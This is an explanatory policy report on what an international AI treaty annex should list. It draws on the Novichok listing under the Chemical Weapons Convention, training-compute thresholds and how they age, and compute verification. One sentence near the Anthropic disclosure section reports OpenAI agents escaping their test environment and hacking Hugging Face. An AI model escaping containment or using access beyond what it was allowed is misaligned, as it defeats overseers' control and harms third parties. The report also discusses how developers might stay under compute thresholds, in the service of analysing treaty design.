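# What an AI control list should list: compute, capabilities, model weights, training methods or data

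## What a control list is and what an AI entry would have to do

A control list is attached to a treaty or law and names the items to which the main text's duties and procedures apply. An item becomes subject to the restrictions once it is added to the list. Treaties usually call the list an annex or a schedule. Governments keep such lists for chemical weapons, hazardous pesticides and goods with both civilian and military uses, fields in which new items appear faster than diplomats can renegotiate a treaty.

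A treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) could work the same way. Its text would set out who must do what, and a committee of experts would update an annex listing the things that states must ban, license or report. The entries could name an amount of computing, a general measure of a model's ability, a dangerous capability that tests reveal, the files that make up a particular model, a training method, or a dataset. Which of these they should name is an open question.

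### Why the list sits outside the text

Treaties are slow to amend by design. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* provides two routes. To change the convention's text, a third of the member states must call for a conference, a majority of all members must vote in favour there with none voting against, and every state that voted yes must then ratify the change. Any one of those states' parliaments can therefore block the amendment by not ratifying it.

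Changes to the list of chemicals follow a shorter process. Any member can send a proposal to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that runs the convention, who has 60 days to evaluate it. The Executive Council, a smaller group of member states, must make a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. The recommendation stands if no state objects in the following 90 days; otherwise, the full conference of members decides at its next session. An approved change normally binds every member 180 days after the Director-General announces it, without ratification. Even without objections, a change normally takes at least 270 days, counting only the objection period and the final wait.

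Some treaties have a standing expert committee review candidates for listing first. The Rotterdam Convention, which covers trade in hazardous chemicals and pesticides, has one that met in Rome in September 2026. Its agenda included as many as 22 notifications about eight candidate chemicals, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's page on the *22nd Meeting of the Chemical Review Committee (CRC-22)*.

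### One entry from start to finish

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 with three schedules of chemicals, which stayed unchanged for 23 years. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* grades the schedules largely by legitimate use. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, Schedule 2 covers those that industry does not make in large commercial quantities, and Schedule 3 covers those that it may make in such quantities.

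The Novichoks, nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed during the Cold War, were missing from the Chemical Weapons Convention's control lists from the start. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that Western governments knew of them by the 1990s but kept them out of the negotiations, partly to protect intelligence sources and partly because an entry would have drawn attention to a new class of poison. On 4 March 2018, an attacker used one in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. That summer, a woman in nearby Amesbury died after spraying her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that held the same agent.

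*Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle 2022) describes the political process. Guatemala raised the idea of changing the list in April 2018. The OPCW's scientific advisers reviewed the open literature and found conflicting structures, no verifiable toxicity data and no commercial use for any of the chemicals. They advised members to consider listing the chemicals. On 16 October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands filed a formal proposal. Russia filed its own in late November, with five groups of chemicals. The Council backed the joint proposal in January 2019 and rejected the Russian one in February, because the OPCW's staff judged that the fifth group did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. In April Russia objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, which sent both to the full conference.

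Russia dropped the disputed group in September. On 27 November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals together in a few seconds, according to the CWC Coalition's *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019). Although no state opposed the change in the end, it took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack and almost 20 months after the first formal proposal.

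The two proposals took different approaches to writing an entry. The joint proposal, whose text is in OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), describes two molecular skeletons, each with four positions where the attached carbon chain can be up to ten atoms long. Kelle calculates that one such family covers about 3 × 10¹¹ molecules, before counting rings and salts. There are 879 possible unringed chains of one to ten carbons. Two of the positions can hold any of these or a bare hydrogen, which gives 880 options each. The other two are on the same nitrogen atom, where order makes no difference, which gives 386,760 pairs. Multiplying 880 × 880 × 386,760 gives the total. Russia's versions of the same two families allowed chains of only one or two carbons and covered seven molecules in all. Russia objected that the broad families might include substances of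 fairly low toxicity.

The conference adopted the broad wording for those two families, but it also accepted an entry from Russia, 1.A.15, that names a single compound. Costanzi and Koblentz warned in April 2020 that this left the compound's close relatives unlisted, and they urged members to cover the whole family. On 20 August, 74 days after the new entries took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. OPCW (2020) reported that the agent in his blood resembled the chemicals in entries 1.A.14 and 1.A.15 but was not itself on the list. The details are in a classified report, so outsiders cannot be sure that the wider wording would have covered the agent, but the gap was where Costanzi and Koblentz had warned of one.

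The poisoning was still illegal, because the convention's main text bans any toxic chemical intended for a prohibited purpose, a rule lawyers call the general-purpose criterion. The schedules only identify which chemicals are subject to routine declarations and inspections, and the annex states that they do not define chemical weapons. Kelle regards this as the main limit of any list and wants members to reaffirm the broad rule behind it. An AI treaty would need to decide whether to have such a rule, since without one it would allow anything missing from its annex. But drafters who included one would face a problem that the chemical convention's negotiators did not. The criterion depends on intent, and one of the dangers that AI treaty proposals address, people losing control of a system, involves no intent to harm.

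### The parts of an entry

An entry has four parts, and the drafters can get any one of them wrong even if the others are right. The table below compares a real chemical entry with an invented AI entry, which is in the right-hand column.

| Part | Novichok entry 1.A.14 | An imaginary AI entry |
|---|---|---|
| Thing named | A family of nerve agents | AI models |
| Test for belonging | The molecule has the stated skeleton, with side chains within the stated lengths | The number of arithmetic steps used in training, under a fixed counting rule |
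| Threshold | Laboratories making under 100 grams a year of all Schedule 1 chemicals together, for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals, need not declare | 10²⁶ steps |
| Consequence | Declare facilities and planned work, admit inspectors, report transfers | Notify the treaty body before training starts |

The test for whether an item belongs on the list needs the most care. Chemists can identify chemicals by CAS registry number, but OPCW relays its scientific advisers' warning not to rely on these numbers alone to decide what a schedule covers. The two chemical families in the joint proposal had no known CAS numbers. An AI model's closest equivalent is its product name, which a developer can quickly change.

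Listing an item can lead to a ban, a licence requirement or a reporting duty. For Schedule 1 chemicals it mostly means heavy reporting, on top of tight limits on where anyone may make them. OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) gave states until 2 October 2020 to declare any undeclared sites that were already working on the newly listed chemicals and would continue in 2021. An inspection then followed as soon as possible. States planning a new site had to give 180 days' notice.

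### How many mistakes an entry can afford

Any test for whether an item belongs on a control list will catch some harmless items (false positives) and miss some dangerous ones. How many false positives are tolerable depends on the consequence of being listed. Suppose developers plan 1,010 training runs in a year, ten of which would produce a dangerous model. A low threshold catches nine of the ten, along with 50 of the 1,000 harmless runs. A high threshold catches six of the ten, along with five harmless runs.

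Let *p* be the share of caught projects that are dangerous, *H* the harm that the measure averts in a dangerous case, and *C* the burden it places on a harmless project. The measure is worth having when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*). If a ban averts 100 units of harm and places a burden of 100 on a harmless project, more than half of the projects it catches must be dangerous. A duty to report averts less harm, say 20 units, because it only tells inspectors where to look. But its burden on a harmless project is perhaps one unit, so it is worth having once *p* passes 1/21, or about 5%. With the low threshold, *p* is 9/59, or about 15%, which easily justifies a duty to report but falls far short of justifying a ban. With the high threshold, *p* is 6/11, which is just enough to justify a ban, but four dangerous projects are missed.

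This also explains how the OPCW's members could put hundreds of billions of molecules under their strictest schedule. The scientific advisers had found no commercial use for any of them, so *C* was close to zero. In AI, a training run that might produce a model able to help a poisoner nearly always produces a model that people use for ordinary work, which puts it closer to the bulk chemicals of Schedule 3. Hardware raises the same problem. CFG's *Double-edged tech*, a think-tank brief from about mid-2024, calls it a possible overreaction to treat each advanced chip as a dual-use item, since several American universities held 100 to 300 of a leading type for academic research.

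For this reason, most treaty proposals accept a crude test. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed them and found that most use the amount of compute as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination.

### Where an entry could attach to a model

A developer starts with a very large amount of data, mostly text. In pretraining, the model learns to predict that data piece by piece, and after each error the training process slightly adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the weights, to improve the predictions. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers and, increasingly, by reinforcement learning, which rewards success at a task. The finished product is the weights, a file that anyone with suitable hardware can run, copy or train again. Running the model also takes computing, called inference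 compute, and a model that reasons at length before it answers uses much more of it. All this computing is measured in FLOPs, and one FLOP is one arithmetic step on numbers with a decimal point.

The candidates for an entry apply at different stages of a model's development. A dataset exists before training starts, and compute and methods describe the training itself. A developer can measure general ability once pretraining is over, but can test for a dangerous capability only once there is a working model. An entry for weights covers a file that already exists.

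An early entry can halt a project before anything dangerous exists, but it rests on a guess about how the model will turn out. It uses a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the danger. A late entry can rest on evidence about the model itself, but by then someone may already have copied the file. Physical form also matters because, as CFG notes, computing hardware is easier to trace than data, algorithms and models, which people can share without effort. Scholefield and colleagues report disagreement over whether a compute limit should cover only pretraining or also post-training and running the model.

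### Four questions for every unit

The same four questions apply to each unit of control, meaning each kind of thing an entry might name. The Novichok case is a standard of comparison.

- **Can it be defined?** Two experts who apply the wording to the same item should reach the same answer. A molecular structure passes easily. Talks on autonomous weapons show what happens otherwise. After more than ten years, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, find states still arguing over whether the word "lethal" belongs in the working description, and they trace such seemingly technical disputes to the states' interest in a wide or narrow scope.
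- **Can it be checked?** OPCW laboratories identified the type of agent used on Navalny from blood and urine. An AI inspector would need something comparable to measure, and a rival government would have to let the inspector measure it.
- **How could it be evaded?** For a narrow chemical entry, altering a side chain may be enough. What matters is the price of evasion: a developer who can stay under the line and lose almost nothing in performance will do so.
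- **How fast does it age?** A poison is as deadly now as it was in 1997. In AI, better methods keep lowering the computing that a given ability requires, so a fixed number drifts away from the danger it was meant to mark, and a revision process with 270 days of built-in waiting may be too slow.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No treaty has an AI annex. The closest equivalent in force is Annex XIII of the European Union's AI Act, which sets out the criteria for identifying the riskiest general-purpose models. Researchers and campaigners have drafted AI treaties, several of which would limit training compute, but no government has adopted one.

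Diplomacy on AI has not gone beyond talks. UN member states agreed in 2025 to set up an independent scientific panel on AI, though Bruun and colleagues judge that many of that year's conversations about AI and security were still exploratory and focused on terminology and identifying the main concerns. ABC News (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that, after a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November. Neither step commits the United States or China to any limit.

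In late November, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study of how the United States and China could turn AI governance goals into specific claims that each side can verify. It discusses verification through oversight, technical proofs and computing infrastructure. The researchers write that some of these mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both governments would accept will take further research and testing.

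## Listing training compute: what is counted and how the number ages

Most laws that single out powerful AI models do so by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to make the model. A treaty annex could do the same with an entry such as "any AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP". Under that entry, two honest developers could report totals for the same model, with one total several times the other. And because training methods keep improving, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP this year can do more than one trained with the same amount last year.

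### Counting the steps

Developers usually estimate the total with a formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are essentially the model's weights, and a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the model multiplies every parameter by some value and adds up the results, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to then adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller operations but is close enough for most purposes.

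DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, is a useful example because its developer published both numbers. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token (its "active" parameters) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model has 671 billion parameters in total, but its "mixture of experts" design sends each token through only a small part of the network. An official who put all 671 billion into the formula would get 6 × 10²⁵, 18 times too high, so an entry has to specify active parameters.

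The other method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one NVIDIA A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at top speed. Real training runs reach only part of that speed. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for pretraining, which fits the estimate above if its chips averaged about 35% of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. But DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, where the same chips have twice the top speed. An inspector who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 40% of the 8-bit top speed would estimate 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than double the formula's result.

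Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no standard method for counting training compute. They consider the exact choice unimportant, since the compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. That is reasonable if a developer that crosses the threshold has to file a report. But if crossing it breaks a treaty, the parties have reason to dispute a factor of two, so the wording has to leave less room for interpretation.

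### What the wording has to settle

**Number format.** California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful models, counts "integer or floating-point operations". The EU's AI Act counts only floating-point operations, so a developer who trained mostly with integers could argue that much of the work does not count. Giving a 16-bit operation twice the weight of an 8-bit one, as US export rules for chips do, would be a mistake when counting training compute, because a developer could then halve the official total by switching to 8-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek showed that a model trained largely in 8-bit arithmetic can still be very good.

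**Post-training.** SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. The EU's total also includes post-training. Heim and Koessler argued against this in 2024, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% of the pretraining compute, and at most about 14% among the large models they knew of. That argument is now much weaker, because xAI's July 2025 chart for Grok 4 showed about as much compute going to reinforcement learning as to pretraining.

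The formula also doesn't fit reinforcement learning, in which the model first writes practice attempts and then learns from some of them. Writing takes two steps per parameter for each token, and learning takes six. If the developer keeps one attempt in eight, each token the model learns from requires 16 steps per parameter for writing, including the discarded attempts, and six for learning. A rule that covered only the learning would count six of those 22 steps.

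**Synthetic data.** Developers now use existing models to write training text for new ones. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, a passage that guides the act's interpretation, counts the compute used to generate this text toward the new model's total. Suppose a model with a trillion active parameters writes five trillion tokens, which takes 10²⁵ FLOP, and a new model with 100 billion parameters trains on them, which takes 3 × 10²⁴. Counting the generation raises the new model's total from 3 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts it over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

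**Failed runs.** Much of a developer's compute goes into experiments and abandoned attempts. The research group Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's 2024 research compute went to experiments rather than the final training of released models. A treaty about dangerous models can reasonably leave out failed runs, since they add nothing to the finished weights, but a treaty meant to slow research as a whole would have to count them.

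**Modified models.** Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and a second company takes the weights and adds another 5 × 10²⁵. Together they have passed California's threshold of 10²⁶. But the definition of a frontier developer in the California Department of Technology's *transparency in frontier ai act* refers to a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on the model. Read literally, it covers neither company. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 handle the case better. Anyone who modifies a general-purpose model with more than a third of its original compute takes on a provider's duties for the modification, and the second company used well over a third. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate test for fine-tuned versions of models it already covered. One condition, according to ETO AGORA's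 *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, was that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

An entry that settled all five points might read:

> This entry covers any AI model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, integer or floating-point, at any precision. The total includes compute used for pretraining, post-training, and generating synthetic data and practice attempts, as well as the training compute of any earlier model whose weights the developer used, whoever trained it. It excludes abandoned runs whose weights the developer did not use.

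This is still far shorter than the Novichok entries, and an expert with access to the developer's records could apply it. How to get those records, or do without them, is a verification question.

### Thresholds in law and in treaty drafts

The threshold varies widely. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that US bills often set a high threshold for training compute. SB 53 adds a revenue test for its heaviest duties, which fall only on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to the National Law Review. Those developers must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the summary in LegiScan's *Bill Text*.

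Two proposals before the US Congress use different criteria. A bill that the AI company Anthropic drafted would treat models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July 2026, varies its duties with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

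Treaty drafts that set a compute threshold tend to ban training above it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international agreements, some of which specify a compute threshold. The strictest well-known limit comes from a 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. The physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes a much higher limit.

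| Rule | Status | Line | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk; notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ operations | Report critical safety incidents; for large developers, also a public safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
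| US Executive Order 14110 | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 | 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Notify the government, report on the security of weights, share results of safety tests |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Circulating in October 2026 | 10²⁵ FLOP | Regulation as a frontier model |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026 | The most advanced models, with tiers by size of developer | Risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports |
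| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | Proposal | 10²⁴ FLOP in total, or 10²³ in post-training | Ban; monitoring of smaller runs from 10²² |
| Aguirre's proposal | Proposal | 10²⁷ FLOP | Ban, with a separate cap on the speed at which a system runs |

The compute limits in the two bans differ by a factor of 1,000. DeepSeek-V3, which is two years old, would be illegal under Scher and colleagues' draft, but could have used 300 times as much training compute and still been legal under Aguirre's. Nobody has measured how much compute a catastrophic model would need, so the difference comes mostly from their views of what is dangerous. Heim and Koessler also describe the risk from models at any given level of compute as highly uncertain when discussing the legal thresholds.

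### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler's paper remains the fullest defence of using compute anyway. They argue that a regulator can use the figure before a training run begins, because the developer can estimate it from its plans. A test of dangerous abilities requires a working model, and the number of users is known only after release. Training compute is also inexpensive to calculate, and a company that rents out the chips can confirm it without learning the developer's secrets. Because compute rises with cost, the paperwork falls on firms that can afford it.

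Training compute is linked to danger through scaling laws, which are measured regularities in which models trained with more compute make smaller errors in predicting text. Models that make smaller errors are usually more capable, and many capabilities, such as finding flaws in software, help attackers as well as defenders. People also rely more heavily on capable models, so failures do more harm.

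Each link in that chain is loose, so Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is a crude proxy for ability and an even cruder one for large-scale harm. They would use it to decide which models regulators examine, then choose safeguards mostly from the results. They accept precautionary measures at the compute threshold if regulators can lift them later. This fits the example of the 1,010 imaginary training runs, where a duty to report was worthwhile even though most of the projects it caught were harmless.

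The treaty drafts that ban training above a compute threshold go against this advice. Their supporters reply that an examination after training comes too late if the danger is a system that people cannot control. If that is right, the ban has to rest on something measurable in advance, and compute is the obvious candidate. But the treaty then depends entirely on the threshold being right and staying right.

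### How the number ages

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had been halving the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of a little under three each year, though the factor could be anywhere from 1.8 to 5.3.

If methods improve by a factor of *g* each year, a model that took *T* FLOP to train at the start takes *T*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. At a threefold annual gain, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP takes 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year and about 4 × 10²³ after three. EU negotiators agreed on their threshold in December 2023, three years ago. If the gain has been threefold, a developer today could match a model that was exactly at the threshold then with 4% of the compute, and the act's presumption would not apply to the new model. The two ends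 of Epoch AI's range give three-year figures of 1.7 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²² FLOP, so a committee that wanted to keep the threshold at a constant level of ability would be uncertain by a factor of about 25 about where to set it.

A fixed threshold can also end up covering too many models. The largest training runs were growing fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote, and at that rate more and more models pass the threshold, including some that later turn out to be fairly harmless by the standards of the day. Heim and Koessler see better methods as a reason to lower a threshold. Their reasons to raise it are evidence that the models just above it pose little risk and the growing number of small firms it covers as computing gets cheaper.

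Revising a threshold also takes time. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of 2.3 during the chemical convention's 270 days of waiting, and by a factor of about 12 over the 27 months that the Novichok entries took. After a delay that long, a threshold that was correct when someone first saw the need for it would be more than ten times too high when it took effect.

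A training-compute threshold ages more slowly for anyone working in secret with few chips, because some algorithmic improvements pay off only in large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, gives an example with invented numbers in which the mixture-of-experts design saves only about 10% in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. If many improvements behave this way, progress at the largest companies overstates what a small project gains from the same methods. The annex committee would need measurements at several scales, including the scale of the threshold.

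### Staying under the line

Heim and Koessler describe training compute as relatively hard to circumvent, because a developer who uses less of it generally ends up with a weaker model. They add that this holds when the model's design and training method stay the same. A developer who wants to stay under a compute threshold can change both, and can also transfer capabilities from existing models.

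The cheapest way to build on another model's training is distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In January 2025, DeepSeek's researchers took an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba and trained it on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by DeepSeek's own reasoning model, R1. It then scored 72.6% on a US high-school mathematics contest. The same starting model scored 47% when they trained it with reinforcement learning instead. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the model went through them twice, the distillation took about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1/6,500 of the EU's threshold. At $2 per hour for an H100 chip, that would cost roughly $2,000.

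The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered a model distilled from a frontier model, even if its own training used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as long as the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. A run like DeepSeek's would not have qualified, because it cost thousands of times less than that. Drafters could instead add the stronger model's compute to the distilled model's total. But the entry would then cover every hobbyist who fine-tunes a small model on a chatbot's answers, and most of them can't find out how much compute went into the chatbot.

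Reusing weights raises a similar difficulty. Alibaba's starting model took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so even a fully cumulative count leaves the distilled version below 10²⁵. If the starting model had exceeded that threshold, each of its thousands of modified copies would have exceeded it too under that count. Distillation and reuse both depend on an existing model that is stronger or took as much compute to train, so they do little to help a developer be the first to reach a new level of ability. A compute limit that every leading developer obeyed could still delay the first model to reach that level, but it would do much less to stop an ability from spreading once someone has built it.

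Reinforcement learning lets a developer concentrate compute on a particular skill, so a run that is small beside pretraining can turn a general model into a strong programmer or hacker. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. At the upper end, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would perform like one trained with 10²⁶. Counting post-training in the total, as the EU and California do, records the FLOP but not the extra ability each one adds, which is why Scher and colleagues' draft sets a separate, lower limit for that stage. The rival measure, pretraining loss, leaves out post-training altogether, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

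No training threshold covers inference compute. Running DeepSeek-V3 takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, so someone with a single hard problem could have it make 1,000 attempts of 100,000 tokens each and use only 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about two millionths of its training compute. Gaining extra ability this way takes little compute for one target, such as a flaw in one piece of software, but a lot for everyday use by millions of people. The model would have to produce about 44 trillion tokens before running it had used as much compute as training it. A developer who serves the public therefore has much more reason to pay for training that exceeds the threshold than an attacker with a single target has.

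### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Until recently, outsiders could only guess how far the newest models were from the legal thresholds, because companies treat their compute totals as trade secrets. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people generally overestimate how much compute the company's Claude models take. He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of AI ability, and that some used considerably less. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the statement the next day in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress and expects that progress may speed up as AI takes over more of the research. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that a follow-up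 post said the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning.

So California's compute threshold, in force for less than a year, already misses most of the year's new models from one of the world's leading developers. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, but the state said that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. McCandlish said that relying on the compute threshold alone had left the incident outside the rules. Compute may not have been the only obstacle, because the law also defines several kinds of reportable incident by the injury or catastrophic harm involved.

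McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and did not name the ones above the line. It is also unclear whether the totals include the compute larger Claude models may have used to generate synthetic data for smaller ones. The EU's rule would count that compute, which could change which models are above the line. In the LessWrong thread, commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and that several of its Opus models took less. If the guess is right, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53, since one model over the line is enough, but the duties that attach to particular frontier models do not apply to most of the models it sells.

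Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it backed SB 53, and since June 2026 it has argued for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. The company believes it trains more efficiently than they do, so more of its models probably fall between the two thresholds. If training efficiency triples each year, a tenfold cut offsets about two years of progress. Had California adopted the lower threshold in June 2026, a model trained with 10²⁵ in mid-2028 would be about as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ at the time of the change.

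David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects that Anthropic's draft bill would eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley. The objection has some force, because a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about seven million hours on H100 chips at 40% of top speed. At $2 an hour, that is about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes the general problem of writing a definition that covers dangerous models without burdening relatively benign ones. Anthropic's answer is to apply the lower threshold only to large developers. That protects start-ups, but in a treaty it would also exempt a small state-backed laboratory with no revenue.

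McCandlish also argued that rules should consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a single training run. Some lawmakers are already moving in this direction. In November 2026, a report to California's governor recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs its own successor (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A revised FRONTIER Act from the same week adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026).

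The disclosure is more troubling for treaty drafters than for California. Two of the three commenters in the LessWrong thread read it as bad news for plans that depend on monitoring compute, because a secret project would be easier than the planners had assumed. Nesov, the third, replies that whether it is bad news depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities take. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that this year's new methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three, so repeating it would still take 10²⁶. That is a large run, but another year of similar gains would bring it down to about 3 × 10²⁵. Koopmanschap and Barten find that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, the first part of enforcement to fail is inspectors' ability to find hidden facilities.

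### An earlier limit on computing power

Governments have set numerical limits on computing power before. From the early 1990s, the United States measured computers for export control in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), calculated from the speed of a machine's processors and the length of the numbers they handled. Exporters needed a licence to sell machines above a set MTOPS figure to certain countries, because officials feared that foreign governments would use fast computers to design nuclear weapons and break codes.

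The figure soon changed. For civilian buyers in a group of about 50 countries that included China, India and Russia, the limit rose as follows.

| Announced | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Over the whole period the limit doubled about every 16 months. Congress at first required a 180-day wait before some of the increases could take effect, and later shortened it to 60 days. Meanwhile, the rules kept applying to ordinary products. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, as powerful enough for the US government to class as a weapon.

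Raising the limit could not stop buyers from linking many cheap, uncontrolled computers into one fast system. The formula also suited newer designs poorly. In April 2006 the US Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which counts only high-precision floating-point operations and gives more weight to processors built for scientific work. The first limit under the new measure was 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second), and it has since risen to 70.

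A computer of 7,000 MTOPS was as useful to a weapons designer after these increases as before. Officials raised the limit because such machines were on sale everywhere and controlling them had become pointless and costly to US manufacturers. An AI threshold would come under the same commercial pressure to rise, while better training methods would give regulators a reason to lower it. If they had set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in December 2023 and raised it fourfold a year to keep pace with the largest training runs, it would now be 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If training efficiency had tripled each year, the models the threshold was originally meant to cover would now take only 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about 1/1,700 of the raised threshold.

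## Checking a compute limit: training runs, chips and clusters

To enforce an entry of 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors have to check whether developers used the amount of compute they stated for declared training runs, and whether anyone carried out a run without declaring it. An undeclared run might use chips that the inspectors already monitor or chips they don't know about, and each case calls for different methods. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, is about proving that a known cluster did no undeclared work, not about finding unknown clusters.

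### Checking a declared run

Inspectors can start with the developer's own records. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking for two estimates of training compute, one based on parameters and tokens and the other on chip-hours. A gap of more than tenfold would be evidence of a breach. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a developer whose run took 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP could report 9.5 × 10²⁴, just under the EU's threshold, without the discrepancy looking unusual.

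Electricity use is another figure to check. A data centre draws roughly one kilowatt per chip, so the seven million H100-hours of a 10²⁵ FLOP run should use about 7 gigawatt-hours. But if all these numbers come from the developer, a developer determined to cheat can invent records that agree with each other.

A cloud company that rents out the chips has separate records. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a scheme in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large run, and the cloud company confirms the notification before granting access to the chips. The board considers this technically feasible. Billing data gives a rough upper limit on the compute a customer used. A customer that rented 20,000 H100s for 60 days could have carried out about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although an inspector couldn't tell from the bill alone whether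 that was one run or a hundred experiments.

The scheme works badly when the developer owns its data centres or belongs to the same company as the cloud provider. Customers can also divide a training run among several providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a calculation that the 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP used to train BLOOM, an open-weight model from 2022, could have been split into 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each.

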